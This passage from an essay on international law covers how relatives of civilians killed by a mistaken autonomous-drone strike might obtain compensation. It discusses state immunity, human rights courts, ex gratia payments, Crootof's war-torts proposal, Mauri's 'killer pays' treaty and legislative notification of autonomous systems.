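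The relatives could also sue in another country, such as their own. They would then face *state immunity*, the rule that one state's courts may not judge another state's sovereign acts, which include military operations. Luigi Ferrini, an Italian whom German forces had deported to forced labour in 1944, sued Germany, and Italy's highest civil court ruled in 2004 that Germany had no immunity for such crimes. Germany took Italy to the ICJ and won in 2012. The judges held that a state keeps its immunity for what its armed forces do in a war, however serious the violation, so immunity also covers a recognition error.

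Some countries make an exception to state immunity for states they list as sponsors of terrorism. In 2021 a Canadian court ordered Iran to pay 107 million Canadian dollars to the families of six people who died when Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner. The families had to persuade the court that the attack was intentional terrorism, which the farmer's relatives could not honestly claim.

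Human rights bodies accept complaints from individuals only against states that have agreed to this. Mauri notes that this excludes the United States, Israel, China and Russia. Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated the strike properly, but in 2021 the court found that it had. A complaint about an attack itself also requires that the attacking state had jurisdiction over the victims. In a case about the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, the court held that states generally do not have such jurisdiction during active fighting. In 2025 it reached a different conclusion about Russia's attacks across Ukraine. It is unclear whether one mistaken strike would be enough to establish jurisdiction.

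Once a court accepts jurisdiction, it might demand more care than IHL does. Mauri cites *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), in which a student shot ten people dead at a school. The police had no specific warning that he would attack, but the judges held that the police should have taken his gun away as a precaution. Applied to the truck case, this reasoning might require an army to stop using a recogniser at the first sign of a problem. Mauri doubts that judges should stretch existing law that far.

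The relatives' own government could take up their claim. This worked after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. American courts dismissed the families' lawsuits, but Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996, before the court had decided whether it could hear the case, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, an average of about $249,000 each, without admitting legal responsibility.

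That settlement took nearly eight years and depended on a government that wanted to pursue the claim. Other governments have waived such claims. In its 1951 peace treaty, Japan gave up its citizens' war claims against the Allies, including those of people who had survived Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If the army in the truck case was fighting rebels in its own country, the farmer's government, which would have to pursue his claim, would be the one that killed him.

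The last possibility is a voluntary payment, often called *ex gratia*, which a state makes without accepting a duty to pay. Germany paid $5,000 to each family affected by the Kunduz strike. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* describes the American compensation scheme as the most extensive, but the scheme's "combat exclusion" would apply to the farm truck. Officials may still offer a condolence payment, which can reach a family much sooner than a court judgment would, but the family cannot demand it and the state sets the amount.

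### War torts

Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) proposes that states be required to make such payments for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation.

Her original proposal made states strictly liable for serious violations of IHL by autonomous weapons, which means liable even if everyone had taken proper care. But if Mauri is right that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, this version would not have covered the careful commander's strike. Extending liability to lawful acts covers it.

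Under the wider proposal, the relatives in the truck case would have to prove that the victims were civilians and that this state's drone killed them. They would not need access to the recogniser or its training footage, or evidence of what the commander was thinking. This helps them greatly when the weapon is one that learns. But on a front where both sides fly similar drones, whose drone the wreckage came from may be disputed.

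Crootof's original proposal let a state defend itself against a claim by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. Ordinary accident law has a similar defence, but Abraham (2023) cautions in *Frameworks for Accountability* that domestic tort principles need adapting before being applied to states at war. A farmer whose fields lie in a war zone may have to accept the risk or lose his harvest, while a driver can usually avoid a dangerous road.

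Some institution also has to hear the claims. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, domestic courts and combinations of these. Crootof had earlier suggested independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims, so that a family would not need a lawyer abroad or a government willing to bring its claim.

Mauri proposes a narrower scheme, which he calls "killer pays". States would remain responsible in the ordinary way for careless attacks, and a new treaty would make them pay for false positives that nobody could have prevented. His model is the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, under which a state that launches a satellite is liable for harm on the ground even if it was not at fault. Even a clear rule like this may lead to a negotiation. After a Soviet satellite crashed in Canada in 1978, the Soviet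 Union eventually paid half of what Canada had claimed, without expressly accepting liability under the convention.

### Would states pay, and would it help?

Governments may object to the cost. Suppose that an army flies 1,000 drone missions a year, that each has a 1 in 500 chance of killing four civilians by mistake, and that the state pays $250,000 per death, about as much as in the Flight 655 settlement:

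expected cost per flight = 1/500 × 4 × $250,000 = $2,000

Paying victims for the whole year would cost about $2 million, which a state that can afford the drones can also afford. A state that bombs cities would pay far more, but the higher cost would not justify denying its victims compensation.

The same figures make deterrence a weaker argument for war torts than compensation. Crootof expects the payments to encourage states to reduce civilian harm. They could discourage unnecessary flights as well as careless ones, because a careful army would pay too. But if a drone costs $50,000, an extra $2,000 will rarely persuade a commander to keep it on the ground. At the German rate of $5,000 per family, the expected payment per flight would be only $10 if the four victims belonged to one family.

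Another objection is that a state that joined the scheme might compensate its enemy's civilians while its own received nothing. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that liability close to strict liability would probably upset the balance of interests in the law of war. For example, an unscrupulous defender might hide launchers among farms partly because each dead farmer would cost the attacker money. A treaty could limit payments to wars between members, but this would exclude many victims, particularly in wars against armed groups. A tribunal could instead make a defender who deliberately exposes civilians bear part of the cost. States that already make voluntary payments do not wait for their enemies to do the same.

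Payment might also replace punishment, because a rich state could treat dead civilians as an operating expense and never discipline anyone. Crootof and Mauri both intend their schemes to exist alongside the present rules, so a state that skipped its tests would still commit a breach, and a commander who meant to kill civilians could still go to prison. This answers the objection in law, but in practice a tribunal that can award money without asking what went wrong may never find out. The tribunal could reduce this danger by making the state hand over the version of the recogniser it used and the test results, even when the state offers to pay at once.

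The most serious difficulty is getting states to agree. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained before the November conference in Geneva that some governments had used the consensus rule to block progress on autonomous weapons, and there was no assurance that the conference would produce a binding treaty even on the weapons' design and use. Mauri admits that the first states to field these weapons might stay out of his treaty. The space convention is only a modestly encouraging precedent, because states expected few satellites to fall on anyone, whereas weapons regularly kill people.

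Crootof replies that governments mainly resist blame. The United States offered compensation soon after shooting down Flight 655, but would not admit fault. Some governments might therefore accept a duty to pay that carries no accusation. A state could also act without the consent of others, for instance by giving families harmed in combat a legal right to the payments it now makes voluntarily. This would be less ambitious than an international tribunal.

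### Telling the legislature

A state can pay the victims' relatives without its citizens learning that it uses such weapons. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system. The notice would confirm who authorised the system and that someone had checked whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate. It would also list the targets and the foreseeable damage. The committee could question the reviewers in private and would publish an unclassified summary.

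The proposal covers offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, not battlefield drones. The researchers examined committees in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one country's, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert action, not for operations under military command. The British committee may examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australian law bars its committee from examining particular operations at all. The classification of these laws is the researchers' own, but the provisions they cite support their main point that committees with access to secrets are often barred from examining current operations.

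They recommend building on Canadian law, under which a minister can postpone a review of a current operation but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends. They also admit that a government could avoid notifying anyone by never formally finding that a system met the conditions, so they would attach the duty to notify to the authorisation itself. No one has tested whether private questioning would expose dishonest notices.

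Suppose a legislature extended the duty to drones that learn. A contractor who retrains a recogniser every night can produce three new versions before a 72-hour deadline expires, so the committee might read about software that the army has already replaced. As with weapons reviews, the choice is between requiring a new notice for every update that could affect targeting and approving limits in advance.

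Notification addresses a lack of democratic oversight. It does not give the farmer's relatives a right to compensation or a court that would hear their claim, and the committee's findings would not be legally binding. At most, a published summary might help the relatives show that the state had authorised the drone and knew of the danger to civilians.
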